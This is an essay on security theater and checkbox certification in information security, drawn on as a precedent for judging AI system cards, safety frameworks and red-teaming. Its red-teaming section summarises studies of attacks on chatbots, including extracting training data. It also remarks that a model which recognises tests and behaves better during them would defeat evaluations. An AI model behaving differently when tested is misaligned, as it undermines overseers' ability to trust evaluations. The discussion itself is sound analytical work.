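# Security theater and checkbox certification as precedents for AI safety

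## What security certificates and AI safety documents claim

Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security, gave the name "security theater" to measures that make people feel secure but do little to protect them. Checkbox compliance is a related problem, in which a company meets the listed requirements of a standard as an end in itself, whether or not its risk falls. Information security, the protection of computer systems and their data, has decades of experience with both problems, including breaches at firms that held valid certificates. It is an obvious precedent for judging the evidence that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) now show customers and regulators, mostly test reports and safety policies. The people who sign security certificates commit themselves to something narrower than most readers suppose.

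When an insurer asks about the front door, a householder might send a photograph of a good lock and the locksmith's receipt. These are part of the house's demonstrable security, which an outsider can check through documents, tests or certificates. The house's actual security is how well it withstands the burglars who really come, and that also depends on whether somebody leaves the kitchen window open. The receipt is genuine and the lock does some good, but the insurer has learned nothing about the window, and a householder who wants a cheaper policy has a reason to spend money on the lock first.

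### How an assessment runs

Companies demonstrate their security mostly through assessments, which work much the same way across schemes. Each assessment starts from a standard, a written set of requirements. Some requirements are very specific. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) forbids shops to keep a card's verification code after the bank has authorized the payment, even if the code is encrypted. Other standards state an aim and let the company choose its own safeguards. Either way, the assessor works through controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures that an audit can check, such as a quarterly review of who has access to which system.

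The scope of an assessment is the set of systems, risks and dates it covers, and the assessed company usually proposes it. Under the payment card standard, the company must trace every place where card data is stored or sent, include every system that could endanger the data if an attacker took it over, and document how it determined the scope, which the assessor then checks. If the company separates its card systems from the rest of its network and the assessor finds the separation adequate, the assessment can be limited to the separated part. Otherwise, the whole network is in scope. The PCI Security Standards Council doesn't require this separation but recommends it, partly because it saves money and partly because data kept in fewer places is easier to protect. A narrow scope can therefore be good engineering, but it can also leave out the system a customer cares about, so anyone relying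 on a certificate has to check what it covers.

Next the assessor collects evidence using the card standard's three methods: examining documents, screenshots, configuration files and logs; observing people at work or systems as they respond to input; and interviewing staff. The assessor may check a sample instead of every machine. The methods do not include trying to break into the system. The standard requires regular security testing, but the company arranges it, and the assessor checks that the tests took place and what came of them.

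A payment card assessor marks each requirement as in place or not, and a control scheduled for next month counts as not in place. Accountants instead write an opinion that gives "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

Judgments also become outdated as staff and systems change, so the company has to renew them. The card standard is more lenient the first time a company faces a requirement. If the standard demands some activity every three months, the company need only show that it did it in the latest quarter and has written procedures for continuing. From the second year, the assessor expects at least four rounds.

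An audit is an examination. Certification, as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) defines it, is an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. People often use these terms, and "attestation", interchangeably. Accreditation bodies formally recognize that a certifier works to international standards. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory, so of two certificates for the same standard, one can come from an accredited certifier and the other from an unaccredited one.

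In accounting, an attestation is an accountant's opinion on a company's own description of its controls. The company writes the description, its managers assert that it is accurate, and the accountant reports whether the evidence supports them. The card industry confusingly calls its final form an Attestation of Compliance. That form indicates, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is an Attestation of Compliance?* (2012), that the company has completed the appropriate assessor's report or self-assessment questionnaire, so a company with an "attestation" may have assessed itself.

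### Four schemes

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an attestation for companies that provide services to other companies, such as vendors of online software. The AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, publishes the criteria, and a licensed accounting firm examines the company and issues the report. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Many reports cover only security. The scheme yields an examination report and no certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, so vendors are wrong to advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified", as they often do.

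SOC 2 reports come in two types, and a Type 1 report concerns a single date. For example, METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) contains an accounting firm's opinion on the platform where METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The firm concluded that, as of August 1, 2025, METR had suitably designed its controls to meet its security commitments, provided that the controls operated effectively on that date and that Amazon, whose cloud hosts the platform, did its part. The firm did not evaluate Amazon's controls or the sandboxes where developers try things out.

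A Type II report covers a period, and the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. QuesTek Innovations (2025) has a Type II report covering three months, from November 27, 2023, to February 26, 2024, while the software company Uplevel has one covering a full year. Both companies can truthfully tell a customer that they have a Type II. A customer is better off asking for the report itself, which must include the accountant's tests of the controls and the results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations and Related Reports* (2022), a table on the US Labor Department's website. According to the same table, SOC 2 reports are restricted to the company and to parties who know enough about the system, such as customers, prospective customers and regulators.

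ISO/IEC 27001 is a certification standard for management systems. It covers how a company identifies risks to its information, chooses safeguards, trains staff, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The 2022 revision lists 93 controls in four groups (organizational, people, physical and technological), according to ISO. Passing the audit means that the company has a working process for deciding what to protect and how, but it does not establish that any particular server would survive an attack. ISO writes the standard, and separate certification bodies issue the certificates. *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, from the certification body NSF, describes a three-year cycle with an audit every year and a recertification audit in the third. Pluro (2026), which makes products more accessible to people with disabilities, gives the scope of its certificate in a single sentence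 covering the design, development, sale, distribution and maintenance of its systems.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to everyone who stores, processes or transmits payment card data, and to anyone who could affect the security of that data. Its twelve principal requirements range from network controls and encryption to logging and written policy, and the PCI Security Standards Council presents them as a minimum. A company with a documented reason for not meeting a requirement as written may substitute other safeguards, which the assessor must validate. The council leaves it to the organizations that run compliance programs, such as the card brands and acquirers (banks that handle card payments for merchants), to decide who must prove compliance. When they want an outside check, a Qualified Security Assessor, whose firm the council has approved, carries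 it out. Salesforce's *PCI Attestation of Compliance (AoC)-Own-Company* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which such an assessor examines the company's systems and processes every year and issues the attestation.

Common Criteria covers products such as firewalls, databases and passport chips. Users can write down their requirements for a type of product in a document called a Protection Profile. Vendors state what their own product does, and testing laboratories check the product against those claims, according to Common Criteria India, that country's scheme. A government-backed body oversees the laboratories. In the United States, according to NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*, approved laboratories evaluate commercial products and a validation body confirms the results. Each certificate applies to a named version. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* list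 of June 2024, for example, has separate entries for FortiOS 6.4.9 and FortiOS 7.0.7, two releases of the same firewall software. The portal lists a certificate for five years unless the holder extends it.

Many entries also carry an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. The number records how thorough the evaluation was, though it is easy to mistake for a measure of how strong the product is. Under the international recognition agreement, other member countries treat a certificate at level 3 or above as level 2 unless the product also meets a profile that the members developed together. Outsiders can see more here than they can with SOC 2, because anyone can read what the laboratory set out to check. The *2024 CC Statistics Report* from jtsec, a testing laboratory, explains that certification bodies send the portal each new product with its certification report and its Security Target,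 the document that sets out the vendor's claims.

### Why buyers ask

A hospital that rents its payroll software cannot inspect the vendor's data center and lacks the expertise to judge its security. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* presents SOC reports as a way for customers to assess the risks of outsourcing. Vendors benefit too, because they can use one examination to answer the same questions from many customers. Some buyers must choose certified vendors or products. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries, and NSA's *Standards & Certifications* describes a program that evaluates commercial products for use in US national security systems.

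Companies also make requests of this kind to their own suppliers. If a shop hires another firm to run its network defenses, and that firm gives no evidence that it meets the card standard's network requirements, those requirements count as unmet in the shop's own assessment. METR reviews Amazon's attestation reports at least once a year, and METR's partners may read METR's own.

The card standard requires a company to monitor, at least once a year, whether its suppliers comply, but this particular rule does not require the suppliers to comply. A company can satisfy it by accurately recording that a supplier does not comply.

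### The AI counterparts

Security deals with attackers, while AI safety also covers harm that a model might do, or help someone do, when nobody is attacking it. AI safety documents are newer than security certificates, and their forms are less settled. Together, the AI safety documents make up visible safety work, the AI safety activity that customers, regulators or the public can see.

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, a developer might commit to certain protections before release if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a weapon. A system card resembles the description a company writes of itself for a SOC 2 report, before any accountant has given an opinion on it. A safety framework resembles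 a standard written by the company it binds.

In an outside evaluation, an organization other than the developer tests the model. METR does this work, and its SOC 2 report could easily be mistaken for a judgment of its tests. The accountants examined how METR protects its evaluation platform and the confidential material on it. Their opinion does not cover whether METR's tests would catch a dangerous model.

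There are also certificates made for AI, including ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, and AIUC-1, which covers AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes AIUC-1 as only beginning to earn credibility. KPMG's notice *The future of SOC reporting* announces a coming revision of the older SOC 2 criteria, with new or expanded considerations for AI.

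How much a reader can infer from any of these documents depends on who else could have obtained one. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 vendors protect their systems well and 50 protect them badly. If 45 of the good vendors and 40 of the bad ones get a certificate, seeing one should raise a buyer's estimate that a vendor is good from 50 percent to about 53 percent (45 out of 85). If only 5 of the bad vendors get one, the estimate should rise to 90 percent. The buyer can't tell from the certificate which case applies. Readers of a system card or a safety framework face the same question that security buyers have faced for decades, which is when a visible sign of safety is evidence of safety itself.

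## Security theater: feeling secure and being secure

Schneier introduced the phrase "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003). Popik's *Security Theater* quotes the passage, in which Schneier wrote that "some countermeasures provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" and called them palliative at best.

The word "security" can mean being secure or feeling secure, and the definition separates the two. Being secure depends on how likely each risk is and how well the countermeasures work, while feeling secure is a psychological reaction to both. Schneier argues in *The Feeling and Reality of Security* that people mostly act on the feeling, and that this usually serves them well because the feeling usually matches the facts.

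Feeling secure and being secure can each occur without the other, so there are four combinations. A shopper who opens a sealed bottle of painkillers feels safe and is safe, because random poisonings are very rare. A traveler who drives because she is too frightened to fly would have been safer on the plane than she feared. An office tenant who takes comfort from the guard checking photo IDs in the lobby may be no safer, since an intruder can carry an ID too. In one of Schneier's examples, a rabbit that looks up from the grass and sees a fox is in danger and feels it.

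Whether theater does any harm depends on how frightened people were to begin with.

### When theater helps

Schneier had often criticized security theater as a waste, but he later took part of that back. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes his visit to friends with a new baby, in a hospital where every newborn wore an ankle bracelet with a radio tag. An alarm went off if a baby passed through the maternity ward doors. Abductors had taken about 233 infants in the United States over the previous 22 years. With about 4 million births a year, each baby's risk was about 1 in 375,000, and he thought the current risk was lower still, mostly because of hospital education programs. Infant mortality, at 1 in 145, was about 2,600 times higher.

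He concluded that the bracelets were there mainly to reassure mothers while doctors took their babies away for tests. He approved because the mothers were more afraid than the risk warranted, and a cheap bracelet made their fear more proportionate.

He says much the same about drug packaging. Tamper-resistant seals appeared on over-the-counter medicines in the 1980s, after highly publicized poisonings. He considers their protection largely theater, because a poisoner can get a syringe through a seal or replace it well enough to fool an unwary buyer. But buyers' fear far exceeded the danger, and the seals reduced that fear.

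His defense also covers lawsuits. A hospital sued over an abduction can show the jury that abductions are too rare to justify bracelets, but the jury will also hear from a weeping mother. The bracelets therefore give the hospital real protection against a legal threat. A lot of paperwork in information security protects the company that keeps it in the same way.

Security theater helps only when people feel less safe than they are. If they already feel safe enough, it makes them feel safer than they are, and Schneier says that politicians and companies usually use it this way. It also takes money, time and sometimes freedom, and he thinks these drawbacks usually far outweigh the benefits.

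The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because somebody has to know the real risk before deciding that the public is too worried about it. Schneier had 22 years of abduction counts to go on. The risk also has to stay low. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reports that someone in the audience at one of Schneier's talks objected that if the danger later grows, people will still feel reassured by the security theater and underestimate the threat.

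The bracelets are also an odd example of theater. Schneier says that their effect on abductions is known but gives no figure, and a door alarm may well stop someone from carrying a baby out. He argues against them as protection because the crime is so rare. There are about ten abductions a year nationwide, so bracelets that worked perfectly in every hospital would prevent about ten. That is an argument about value for money, and a measure can be poor value without being a sham. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, defines theater more strictly, as measures that make people feel more secure without doing anything to make them more secure, and the bracelets probably don't meet that definition.

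### What isn't theater

A weak control reduces the risk a little. A cheap bicycle lock stops a thief who would otherwise ride the bike away, and delays one with bolt cutters by a few seconds. An owner who knows this has bought real but limited protection. The lock becomes security theater when the shop claims it can withstand bolt cutters.

A deterrent works through what the attacker believes, so it can succeed without any physical effect. A burglar fooled by an empty camera housing over a shop door may try the next shop. Schneier's examples of security theater include the National Guard troops posted in American airports after the September 11, 2001 attacks with no bullets in their guns. They lacked the training to be useful at the checkpoints, but he thinks posting them was probably right anyway, to calm the public. His essay doesn't consider that they might also have deterred attackers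 who didn't know the guns were empty. That kind of deterrence ends when the secret gets out, as this one did.

Security hygiene measures, such as locking an unattended screen or installing updates promptly, remove many small and common risks for almost no money. They cost so little that they are worth taking even though nobody can identify the breaches they prevented. But a company is wrong to present these measures together as evidence that it could withstand a skilled attacker.

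It is useful to distinguish theater from fraud, although Glaskowsky calls theater "a kind of fraud". Fraud involves a false statement of fact, as when an auditor fabricates a report, but theater can occur without one. The guard does look at each ID, and both he and the building's owner may believe that it helps. A customer can uncover fraud by checking whether the work was done, but this won't expose theater, where the work was done.

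### A test for theater

Three questions sort most cases. What threat should the measure counter? How would it stop that threat? What result would show that it doesn't?

The three questions owe a lot to an older list. In 2002, Schneier proposed asking what problem a security measure solves, how well it solves it, what new problems it adds, what it costs, and whether it is worth the cost. He thought only two of the airline security measures since September 11 had real value: reinforcing the cockpit door and convincing passengers to fight back. He placed the others somewhere between a marginal improvement and a placebo. The three questions leave out cost, so a measure can pass them and still be a waste of money, as the bracelets may be.

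Asking what result would count against a security measure is a response to a problem described in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016). A successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the attack may not have come yet. So nobody can refute a claim of the form "without this measure, you are not secure".

To refute the rule that a secure password must have more than six characters, someone would have to show that a password of six or fewer characters is secure, and years without trouble don't show that. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this doesn't refute the rule. New attacks can therefore add measures to the list of things everyone must do, but no evidence can remove one, which partly explains why security checklists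 only get longer.

"Training improves security" is just as impossible to refute. A narrower claim is that over the next eight months, trained employees will click on fewer harmful links than untrained ones. This claim can be refuted because it names a period, an event that someone can count, and a comparison group. But fewer clicks do not necessarily mean better security, and an attacker may not use email at all.

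The lobby guard's check has no clear way of stopping anyone. The bracelets do better, because a hospital can test the alarm by carrying a tagged doll through the door. But with about ten abductions a year in the whole country, no single hospital could tell from its own records whether the bracelets reduce them.

### Phishing training

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Most large employers train their staff against phishing, and all three questions have clear answers for this training. The threat is that an employee falls for a message, the training should teach employees to spot such messages, and it has failed if trained employees click as often as untrained ones.

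*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) studies phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center that sent its staff simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023. After exclusions such as inactive accounts, the study covered 19,789 employees, whom the medical center had randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in an email saw either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise, and the training was either generic or tailored to that email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error page that did not mention phishing. The researchers varied the order in which people received the ten different emails, so that a month of easier emails would not be mistaken for improvement.

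The trained groups clicked less often, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. That is 17 fewer clicks for every thousand emails. In relative terms, the odds of clicking were about 9.5 percent lower, and chance is an unlikely explanation (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 percent). The choice of email mattered far more than the training, as these four show:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four trained groups |
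|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by about two thirds, but few people clicked on that email even without training. Training barely reduced clicks on the vacation email. At these rates, an organization of 10,000 people would have about 3,100 clicks on the vacation email without training and about 3,075 with it, and an attacker may need only one click.

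Ho and colleagues also looked at the annual security course, a set of videos and quizzes. How recently employees had completed it made no significant difference to whether they clicked. This is weaker evidence than the randomized result because every employee had to take the course, which left no untrained group for comparison. The results would look the same whether employees remembered the lessons permanently or never learned them. The researchers rely on earlier studies in which scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within about five months.

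The effect was small partly because few people read the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. The pages also reached only those who had just clicked, typically about a tenth of the staff in each round, although 56 percent clicked at least once over the eight months. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who got one and didn't finish. They may just be more careful people, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished the static pages did no better than those who didn't.

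Other field studies mostly agree. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make people more resilient and could make them more susceptible. A smaller follow-up by Lain and others, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, people who received only an email warning them of consequences did just as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the reminder.

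*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), however, reported that simulated emails with immediate feedback reduced susceptibility by 52 percent within six to eight months, though it acknowledges that its design did not fully eliminate confounding factors. A fall over time is hard to interpret when one email can catch 2 percent of people and another 31 percent, so the randomized comparison by Ho and colleagues deserves more weight. That comparison comes from one medical center, though, and measured only clicks. It did not measure whether training affects employees' reporting of suspicious emails, which Lain and colleagues found can give a large company fast warning of a new attack.

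On this evidence, embedded phishing training is a weak control rather than theater in the strict sense. The title of UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, overstates the result, since the training did prevent some clicks. But the university has also told its staff to "Be a Human Firewall". That slogan is closer to theater than the training is, because a firewall that lets through 30 percent of the traffic it should block is a poor one.

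Organizations have other reasons to continue the training. The US health department recommends annual courses and monthly simulations for medium and large healthcare organizations, and Ho and colleagues note that companies train staff partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. A completed course is easy to document. Ho and colleagues think the money may do more good if spent on technical defenses, such as hardware keys for logging in, or password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. These defenses protect people who have already been fooled.

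### AI red-teaming

In a red-team exercise, some participants act as the enemy. The US military used the term by the 1960s, for teams that modeled the behavior of the Soviet Union. AI developers use it for attempts to make a model produce something harmful, so that they can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. The practice became popular quickly. Less than a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, and a US presidential order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times.

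Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether this confidence was justified. They examined six publicly documented red-teaming exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. In all six exercises, the red team found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but the findings never led to a decision against releasing the model.

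That second result is hard to interpret, though it looks damning. A company that shelves a model after a bad red-team report has little reason to disclose it, so public records will tend to omit such cases. The developers also proposed or made repairs, which may have been the right response.

More troubling, developers often gave no specifics about repairs, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a problem had gone away. Feffer and colleagues describe one case in which researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data and notified OpenAI. The company changed the system only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after notifying it. This was one of the better outcomes, because most of the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported persisted.

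In "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", Feffer and colleagues regard red-teaming as a necessary test and allow that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors. Their charge of theater is limited to companies and officials who offer it as an answer to every regulatory concern. They warn that it could become a stamp of approval, with companies citing the exercise as an assurance without giving details of what they found or fixed.

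Practice had advanced somewhat by 2025. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a Microsoft team describes imitating real attacks on whole products, not just the models inside them. The team also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, published later that year, criticizes the field as a whole for still concentrating on technical flaws in models and neglecting what cybersecurity had already learned about red teaming. Both accounts can be right, since the Microsoft team was describing only its own work.

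Applying the three questions to red-teaming shows where it is open to the charge of security theater. Some developers in the 2024 review were looking for a specific threat, such as risks to national security, but more were looking for harmful behavior in general. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to return to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, which left the difficult kinds untested. Red-teaming finds weaknesses, but it doesn't stop a threat unless someone else repairs them. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release that its employer wants, and an outside team usually has no power to block one.

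Harm that turns up after release in an area a red team had covered would count against the exercise. Outsiders can recognize this only if the report lists the areas covered, so Feffer and colleagues want reports to name the significant risks that evaluators knowingly left out.

A successful attack proves that this version of the model produced this output from this input, which refutes any claim that it never would. Herley's asymmetry applies when a red team finds no flaw. The value of that result depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one.

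Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a particular dangerous flaw. If a red team that would catch the flaw nine times out of ten finds nothing, the chance that it exists drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the team would catch it only two times out of ten, the chance drops only to about 44 percent. The company can truthfully say in both cases that expert red-teamers looked for the flaw and did not find it. A developer could estimate the catch rate by planting a known flaw in a copy of the model and seeing how often the team finds it. A model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it would lower the catch rate.

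Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, since a full list of successful attacks would help attackers. Feffer and colleagues accept this, but they want a report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the model went through. None of the six public cases gave the full cost of the exercise, which would be of almost no use to an attacker but would give customers some idea of how hard the team had looked.

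## How a firm can pass its audit and still be breached

A certified company can be breached even if its auditor was careful and honest. Similarly, a fire inspector can write an accurate report on a school that later burns. The fire may start in an annex that wasn't on her list. The caretaker may padlock an emergency exit the week after her visit. Or she may have counted an extinguisher on every landing without discovering that half of them were empty.

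A firm can pass a security audit and still be breached for several reasons. An attacker may enter through a system outside the audit's scope, or the system may change after the audit. The auditor may also have confirmed that a control exists without testing whether it works. Each gap needs a different fix. More frequent audits still miss systems outside the scope, and widening the scope doesn't show whether the controls work. After a breach, it can be hard to tell which gap let the attackers in.

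### Heartland Payment Systems

Heartland Payment Systems carried card payments between shops and card networks such as Visa. By 2009 it had more than 250,000 clients and processed 4.2 billion transactions a year. That year its chief executive, Robert Carr, described the breach at a workshop held by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Cheney (2010) wrote up his account in *Heartland Payment Systems*.

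The attackers got in through a web form whose code was about eight years old and vulnerable to SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a badly written form passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. An attacker can type a command where the form expects a name, and the database will carry it out. The target was Heartland's payroll program, according to an investors' complaint. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey accepted the complaint's allegations as true in order to rule on a motion in *In re Heartland Payment Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2009).

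Justice Department prosecutors dated the start of the attack to about December 26, 2007. (Insurers who later sued over the breach put it in July 2007, according to Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach*.) The intruders had access to the corporate network, but card data moved through a separate payment network. They spent almost six months trying to reach it while hiding their activity and evading several anti-virus programs. Once there, they installed a "sniffer", software that copies data as it passes. Prosecutors put the theft at more than 130 million card numbers.

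An assessor found Heartland compliant with the payment card standard in April 2008, according to the company's own statement (*Statement from Heartland Payment Systems*, posted by Dissent, 2009). The intruders reached the payment network in May. Heartland argued in its defense that it had been certified in each of the past five years and had changed nothing significant in the few weeks between the latest certificate and the intrusion (*Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant*, 2009).

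If that is right, the gap in dates can't explain the breach. The web form already had the flaw in April, and by the prosecutors' dates the thieves had been inside the corporate network for at least three months when the assessor signed.

Carr concluded that auditors needed a wide enough view to notice when an attacker could reach the payment system by first breaking into another network. He also called the card standard a minimum and said that about 7 percent of Heartland's technology staff worked on security.

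Two insurers that had paid Heartland $30 million between them blamed the quality of the checking and sued the assessor to get the money back. A Heartland spokesperson had confirmed to Digital Transactions that the assessor was Trustwave, a security company in Chicago. iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks* reports the insurers' allegation that Trustwave had also supplied monthly scans and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, and had still detected neither the SQL attack nor the malicious software that followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach* reports that Visa's own investigation found eight violations of the standard despite Trustwave's clean reports. MSSP Alert's *Trustwave Says Security Breach Lawsuit Is Without Merit* reports that Trustwave, which like the other parties had money at stake, replied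 that the claim was too late and unwarranted, and that its contract made clear that an assessment was no guarantee.

Even a careful assessor might have missed the flaw. After the breach, Heartland had to hire a forensic investigator, who knew that thieves had got in and needed only to find out how, which took six weeks. An annual assessor works from samples, has hundreds of other requirements to check, and has no particular reason to suspect an intruder.

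### Target and the weeks after the audit

Target, the American retail chain, looks like a clearer example of the gap between the audit date and the breach. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) reports that auditors certified Target under the card standard in September 2013 and that the breach came in November. It compromised 40 million payment cards, which *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) attributes to insecure practices inside Target's own networks. Finextra's *PCI security vendor Trustwave named in Target breach suit* reports that two banks also sued Trustwave over this breach, alleging that it had cleared Target in September and missed obvious weaknesses. That is only an accusation, and *Compliance Cautions* doesn't name the assessor.

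Target's security could have slipped in the two months between the audit and the breach. But if its staff were already working insecurely in September, the auditors either didn't look at those practices or looked and passed them, and a second audit in October might well have had the same result. We can't tell from the dates alone which happened.

The way companies prepare for audits is better evidence for the date gap. A card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often put off fixing the weaknesses their penetration tests reveal, then assign one or two full-time employees to fix them in the 30 to 40 days before the inspection, to finish just in time. The 2016 card standard set no deadline for those repairs. New York City's cyber command spent about four months preparing for a 2018 audit of how it handles federal tax data. Power companies often spend a year preparing for auditors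 who come every three years and stay about a week. An auditor who arrives after such preparation sees the company at its best, but the customers who rely on the result will deal with it on ordinary days.

A system can also become less safe while nobody touches it, because attackers learn new methods. Carr told the Philadelphia workshop that thieves had only recently begun to go after card data in transit instead of data in storage. An earlier victim was the grocery chain Hannaford Brothers, whose breach exposed 4.2 million card numbers and became public in March 2008, a month before Heartland's certificate. Carr thought the industry should have understood the technique within weeks, but thieves had already used it many times before they used it on Heartland. He had an obvious interest in presenting the attack as new. The thieves first got in by SQL injection through a web form, the sort of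 flaw that regular audits ought to catch.

### Faults in the standards themselves

Stevens and colleagues asked what could still go wrong if a company did exactly what a standard requires. They did not consider dates or auditors' competence.

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, went line by line through three American standards: the 2016 version of the payment card standard, the Internal Revenue Service's rules for agencies that hold federal tax data, and one of the standards that protect the power grid's computers. At least three researchers examined each document, at first separately, and the team kept a problem only if everyone who had read the document agreed on it. They found 148 problems and rated each for likelihood and severity. Then they showed 49 of them, weighted toward the serious ones, to four experts who worked with these standards.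 The experts could confirm a problem, call it plausible at some other organization, or reject it.

| Standard | Separate controls | Problems found | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

A literal reading of the documents seems fair because all four experts had seen auditors use them as line-by-line checklists, even though people who write standards often mean them as guidance.

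Some problems concern scope. The 2016 card standard applied its safeguards only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company with no security anywhere else could pass. The researchers noted that an attacker could break into a neglected machine nearby and move across from there. They judged that this would seldom happen but would do critical damage when it did. Heartland fits this description, as the thieves there also crossed from one network to another. The people revising the standard told the researchers that the next version would cover the whole network, but the 2024 version still lets a company limit its assessment to a properly separated part.

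Under the tax rules, an agency must protect tax information it received from the Internal Revenue Service, but it may drop the protection if it replaces the information with identical information from another source. The researchers compared this to declassifying a top-secret document because somebody is selling a copy on the black market.

Other requirements don't go deep enough. The tax rules require a list of the devices on the network, but they don't require anyone to check it against a list of the devices that ought to be there. A machine plugged in by an intruder could be listed as legitimate, and an auditor would find the inventory complete. The card standard relied on anti-virus software alone to keep out malicious programs. The researchers rated this a high risk, and Heartland's intruders had got past anti-virus software. To check that a company wasn't keeping card data it should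 have deleted, the standard had assessors look at a sample of machines, even though card numbers follow a fixed format and a program could search every machine for them.

A few rules reward companies for doing less. Under the card standard, assessors did extra checks on automated monitoring only if a company had installed it, so a cautious manager could avoid a bad mark by not installing it. The power grid expert said that regulators fine power companies for violations the companies find and report themselves, so a company that looks harder for violations may pay more in fines.

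The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems they reviewed and judged another 10 plausible, but all but one of the confirmations came from the card and tax standards. The power grid expert had helped write his standard, so he may have been protecting his own work. He also reasonably objected that it belongs to a larger set of documents, and that other parts of the set close some of the gaps. Because the researchers deliberately showed the experts more of the serious problems, the results don't imply that three quarters of all 148 would hold up. Each problem is also a judgment about what might happen, not a record of an actual breach.

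The New York officials made one of their two rejections because their organization always encrypts the whole tax record, including the names of a taxpayer's relatives, which the rules leave unprotected. The city was safe from this fault in the standard because it did more than the standard required. Many organizations evidently do, since *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) studies the measures that companies add voluntarily to fill gaps in compliance programs. A customer can't tell from a certificate which companies have added such measures.

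### A shop with 35 flaws

Auditors never visit most shops that take cards. Card brands and banks generally require on-site audits only of merchants with more than a million transactions a year, and not always then. Smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pass a remote scan of their website, run by a company that the council behind the card standard has approved.

Rahaman and colleagues tested these scans by building an online shop with 35 security flaws. Six of the flaws, such as storing the cards' verification codes in the shop's database, were invisible from outside. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and the council's rules require a shop to fix 26 of those before it can pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the council. After each company's first scan, they fixed only what the company told them to fix, had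 the shop scanned again, and counted the flaws that remained when it got its certificate.

| Scanner | Approved? | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper company runs its scans on the more expensive one's equipment. The companies are unnamed because some of them forbid customers to publish test results.

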